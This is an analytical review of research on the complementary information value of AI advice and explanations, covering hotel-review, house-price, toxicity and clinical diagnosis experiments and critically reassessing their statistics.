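An organisation that gives its staff an AI adviser has to choose a model and decide what to show alongside its advice. The most accurate model is not necessarily the best choice. A model may become more accurate by getting better at things the staff already know, and Amin and colleagues point out that this kind of improvement adds little to the staff's decisions. Guo and colleagues suggest comparing models and explanations by their complementary information value instead. This is useful only if a higher value leads to better decisions by real people, and the evidence for that is mixed.

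### Why an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent

An AI's explanation might be a list of the features that mattered most, a text with the influential words highlighted, or a few similar cases. Guo, Ustun and Hullman treat it as one more signal. If software computes the explanation Z from the case features X and the AI's recommendation A, then

R(X, A, Z) = R(X, A)

An ideal agent who has X and A could compute Z itself. Likewise, if X includes everything the AI used, then R(X, A) = R(X), because an agent who sees the whole scan and knows what every detail implies doesn't need the AI's recommendation.

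The result no longer holds if the AI has information that the person can't see. Suppose the AI's file in each of the hundred cases records which machine made the scan, but the doctor's doesn't. An explanation that includes this detail then raises the benchmark from 76 to 84.

People seem to value this kind of access. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 crowdworkers could open the documents the AI had used. They overwhelmingly named these documents as their most useful source, whether or not they also saw an explanation and whether or not the AI was right. These are self-reports, though, and people can be wrong about what helped them.

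Anyone who expects an explanation to help when the person already has all the AI's information is assuming that the person falls short of the ideal. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe three ways this can happen:

- A *misinformed* agent perceives the features imprecisely. An explanation can help if it is easier to use than the features themselves.
- A *misoptimizing* agent works out the right probabilities but sometimes picks the wrong action. An explanation can help this agent judge whether the AI's recommendation is correct, and then adopt it.
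- An *uninformed* agent has no idea how the features or the recommendations relate to the state. This agent has no way to judge an explanation, which therefore helps only if it gives direct information about the state, such as the probability that the AI is right.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest calculating three quantities, the first of them before any experiment. With b for the decisions people make without the explanation, they are:

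- *theoretic value*: R(X) − R(∅)
- *human-complementary value*: R(X) − R(b)
- *behavioural value*: people's average payoff with the explanation minus their average payoff without it

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation. It is a check on the task, because an explanation can't be worth much if the features it explains are worth little even to an ideal agent. The human-complementary value excludes information that people's decisions already reflect. Experiments measure the behavioural value, which can be negative.

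To compare explanations, the researchers also calculate what each one conveys by itself, R(Z) − R(∅), and what it adds to people's decisions, R(b, Z) − R(b). They warn that these figures may not rank explanations by how much they help in practice. For the person who scores 75 in the hundred cases, for instance, knowing which machine made the scan is worth nothing by itself and adds nothing to their final answers. But if an explanation that names the machine prompts them to follow the AI on scans from the new machine and ignore it on the others, their score rises to 84.

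Fok and Weld argued that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's recommendation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman disagree because a signal that conveys little about the answer, such as a statement that the AI is unreliable, may still help people make better use of what they know.

### Explanations for hotel reviews and for sentiment

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied these measures to Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment and to another part of the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. The table gives the behavioural value of each explanation.

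| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of influential words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of random words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Four types | 0 to +1 | all within −1 to +2 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Four types | −2 to 0 | all within −3 to +1 |

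The information values fit this pattern. For the hotel reviews, the decisions people made without explanations captured only about a fifth of the available value. The real heatmaps and the similar reviews could each supply 26% to 39% of what those decisions lacked. For sentiment, one type of explanation conveyed about half of the available value by itself, but no type added much to what people's decisions already reflected. The researchers conclude that their method would have predicted the disappointing result before anyone ran the study.

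The random heatmaps make this less convincing. They highlighted words at random, so they added no information, but they still raised accuracy by 7 points. Most of the benefit of the real heatmaps may therefore not depend on which words they highlighted. Any highlighting probably made the AI look more credible, which would help because the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 62%. On the book reviews, people were slightly more accurate than the AI, so comparing the two accuracies could have led to the same prediction.

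The researchers also tried the method on an audit of language models. The task was to decide whether a small model had learned from toxic comments, given its input, its output and descriptions of one to five active features. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into patterns that people can label. An ideal agent would get nearly all the value from the first three features, but the actual decisions kept improving, from a gain of 2 points with three features to 4 points with five. Another language model made these decisions in place of a person, so human auditors may respond differently.

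### From predictions to the value of predictions

The other way to use information value is to build it into the explanation. Guo and colleagues start from SHAP, a popular method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP uses Shapley values to divide a single prediction among the features, according to how much revealing each one changes the model's expected prediction. Guo and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts that a house will sell for $134,900. SHAP attributes −$13,300 to the lack of a fireplace, −$7,500 to the construction date of 1900, and smaller amounts to the other four features. The six contributions add up to −$22,300, the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction.

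These figures show why the prediction is low, but not which parts of it would be news to the buyer. To find those parts, the researchers need a measure of what a signal adds in a single kind of case. Suppose the signal really has the value v, but someone tells the ideal agent that it is v′. The *instance-level information value* of v′ over a person's decisions b is

ILIV(v′) = r(v′, b) − r(∅, b)

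Here r(v′, b) is the agent's average payoff when it sees the person's decision and believes the signal is v′, taken over cases where the signal is really v. The other term is the agent's payoff in the same cases when it sees only the decision. The value is highest when v′ is correct and can be negative otherwise. With correct signals, the average of this value over all cases is the complementary information value.

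In the hundred cases, an agent that already has the human's recommendation gains 12 points of accuracy from learning the AI's recommendation and the kind of case. The whole gain comes from kind P, where the agent gets 43 of 50 cases right instead of 31. In kind Q it gets 41 of 50 right either way. If someone wrongly told the agent that the Q cases were of kind P, it would follow the AI and get only 33 of them right, a loss of 8 points.

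*ILIV-SHAP* combines the two ideas. Like SHAP, it reveals the features in every order, but after each step it records the instance-level value of the partial prediction instead of the prediction. A feature scores highly if it moves the prediction in a way that would improve on people's own decisions. If a house has no garage and people already allow for this, the garage feature may have a large SHAP value and a small ILIV-SHAP value.

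### The house-price experiment

Guo and colleagues tested both uses of information value in a preregistered experiment with 421 people in the United States. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features. They then saw an AI's prediction for each house and could revise their estimate. They earned $3 plus a bonus that shrank as their squared error grew.

The researchers took two of the six features, the year of the last remodelling and a rating of the materials and finish, and made them useless to people by renaming them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaling the numbers. One AI, called the richer model here, used all six features, while the poorer model used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the richer model's inputs so that the two models would be about equally accurate.

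| Model | Features used | Average error | Complementary information value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | All six, with noise | 14.30% | 4.61 points |
| Poorer | The four that people could interpret | 14.51% | 2.00 points |

Participants saw the prediction alone, the prediction with SHAP values, or the prediction with SHAP values and highlights based on ILIV-SHAP. The highlights marked features whose scores were equivalent to at least 25 cents of bonus. This threshold was demanding because each model's whole prediction was worth less than that for an average house. The researchers calculated the scores from estimates collected earlier from other people, so the highlights showed what people generally missed rather than what each participant had missed.

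The table shows how much participants' average percentage error fell after they saw the AI's prediction, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Model | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) |
| Poorer | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |

With the richer model, the highlights reduced error more than SHAP alone (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010). This was one of Guo and colleagues' hypotheses, and they report that the highlights did not significantly lengthen the task.

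That summary leaves out the poorer model, with which the highlights did about as much harm as they did good with the richer one. Averaged over the two models, the error fell by about 6.1 points whether people saw the highlights, SHAP alone or no explanation. Highlights may therefore be worth adding only when the AI provides a good deal of information that people don't have.

The evidence that complementary value identifies the better model is weaker still. Pooled over explanations, error fell by 6.24 points with the richer model and 5.96 with the poorer one, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.555, corrected for four comparisons). Without the correction, p would still be about 0.14. The richer model led only in the condition with highlights. In the other two, participants improved slightly more with the poorer model, although its complementary value was less than half as large.

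These figures may also be less precise than they appear, because the significance tests treat all 5,052 revised estimates as independent even though each participant made 12. If improvements by the same person had a correlation of just 0.05, the advantage of highlights over no explanation would no longer be significant after the correction. At a correlation of 0.09, their advantage over SHAP would also no longer be significant.

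A more basic problem is that the published regression formula has terms for condition and round, but none that lets the improvement between rounds differ by condition. Under such a model, errors shrink by roughly the same proportion in every condition, so the biggest reduction in points would appear wherever errors were biggest to begin with. The researchers may have fitted a fuller model than the one they printed. If they didn't, the differences in the table are not good evidence about explanations.

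Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they built the complementarity into it. They renamed two features, which guaranteed that the richer model had information people didn't. In real work, nobody knows in advance which features people can't use.

### Why people gained more than the AI's new information was worth

Participants who saw the poorer model's predictions improved by 5.31 to 6.33 points, although its complementary value was only 2.00. This is possible because complementary value is measured from the calibrated score, which already corrects for people's consistent mistakes. People who don't know Ames might guess too low for almost every house, and either model would help them correct this if it was reasonably accurate.

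The relationship can be written exactly, as a version of the formula for realised gains in the previous section:

realised gain = complementary value + optimization loss before advice − shortfall after advice

The shortfall is the distance between the assisted decisions and R(b, A), the best score possible with the person's first answer and the AI's advice. In the hundred cases, the human alone scores 72 and has no optimization loss. The AI's recommendation adds 4 points, and the person who scores 75 ends up 1 point short of 76, so the gain is 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. (The shortfall can be negative if advice prompts people to use features that their first answer didn't reflect.)

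Complementary value is therefore only one of three terms, and a model with plenty of it won't help much if people leave most of it unused.

### Four tasks with different amounts of potential

Guo and colleagues also used data from Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) to look for a relationship between potential and actual gains. In that study, 1,088 people made 34,783 predictions in four yes/no tasks (Art, Sarcasm, Census and Cities) and reported their confidence before and after seeing an AI's confidence. The table uses squared error, and its last column divides the actual reduction in error by the complementary value.

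| Task | Complementary value of the AI | Error before advice | Error after advice | Reduction | Reduction as a share of complementary value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.243 | 0.185 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.177 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.196 | 0.162 | 0.034 | 37% |

The results give only limited support to the researchers' conclusion that complementary value predicts the improvement. Art comes first on both measures, but Census has more complementary value than Cities and less than half the improvement. Sarcasm has 77% more complementary value than Cities but only 9% more improvement. The correlation across the four tasks is 0.69. With so few tasks, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about three times in ten.

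The tasks also differ in subject, difficulty, and how much people trust an AI to help with them. A better test would vary the complementary value while keeping the task the same. The house-price experiment did this, and the pooled difference was not significant.

### Training a model to point out what a recommendation misses

No replication of the house-price experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026, but some of the same researchers have tested the idea in another form. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to read a text and name the details that an existing recommendation has missed. Training rewards the model for details that would improve an ideal agent's payoff when added to the recommendation.

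In a preregistered experiment, 232 people judged whether a chatbot's last reply in a conversation was toxic. The correct answer was the majority vote of a large pool of annotators. Everyone saw the conversation and a recommendation, which was the label given by one demographic group of annotators. Each participant judged seven conversations under each of four conditions.

| Additional help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
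|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0 to 53.9 |
| Features chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% | 44.0 to 51.9 |
| Another AI's direct prediction | 48.2% | 43.8 to 52.3 |
| Complementary details | 60.9% | 56.7 to 65.1 |

The direct prediction offered an ideal agent the most information, but it didn't help people. The complementary details helped, although the fitted model implies that about one participant in six gained nothing from them. This is better evidence for the approach than the house-price experiment, because the effect is large and the analysis accounts for repeated answers by the same person.

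It is still unclear why the details helped. They came with an excerpt from the conversation and a sentence of explanation, which the direct prediction lacked, so the format may have mattered as much as the choice of details. People also did far worse than the original recommendation allowed. It was right 84.7% of the time across the dataset, so unless the selected conversations were unusual, anyone who copied it would have easily beaten all four groups. The complementary details raise an ideal agent's accuracy by only about 3 points, from 84.7% to 87.8%. People gained 11 points, probably because the details helped them understand the information they already had.

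Language models can benefit in the same way. The researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. It was right 76.6% of the time when given the paper and its human-written reviews, and 78.9% when also given complementary details extracted from those reviews. An ideal agent would have gained nothing from the extracted details, because the reviews already contained them.

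### Potential and actual gains in seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, bring together seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's, and then decided. They ask when a team beats both of its members. If the team never departs from an answer on which the human and the AI agree, this requires two things:

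- when the final answer follows the human against the AI, the human is right more than half the time
- when the final answer follows the AI against the human, the AI is right more than half the time

The team's score differs from the AI's only when the team follows the human in a disagreement, and from the human's only when it follows the AI. In the hundred cases, the person who scores 75 follows the human in 10 disagreements. On average, the human is right in 4.5 of these and the AI in 5.5, so the team scores 1 point less than the AI.

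The table uses the published counts to compare each team's potential with its results. The room for improvement is how far a team could have beaten its better member by adopting the correct answer whenever either member had it. This measure uses hindsight, so it overstates what an ideal agent could achieve.

| Study | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Room for improvement (points) | Actual improvement (points) |
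|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 16.3 | +9.4 |
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 14.4 | −3.0 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 12.0 | +1.6 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 10.2 | +3.4 |
| ECG | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 9.9 | −3.6 |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 9.4 | −5.6 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 8.9 | −0.5 |

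Clinicians using the AI did better than either alone in the three studies where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone in the other four. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting its errors. Their counts point to the opposite problem, that clinicians were reluctant to accept the AI's corrections. In the four studies where the team did worse than the AI, clinicians gave up a correct answer in only 14% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but kept a wrong one in 66% of the cases where the AI was right.

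People who mostly keep their own answers do well when they are more accurate than the AI, regardless of what the AI might have added. The knee MRI study had the second-most room for improvement, but its team did worse than the AI alone. In a hospital like the one in that study, a model with more complementary information would probably make little difference until doctors accepted more of its advice.
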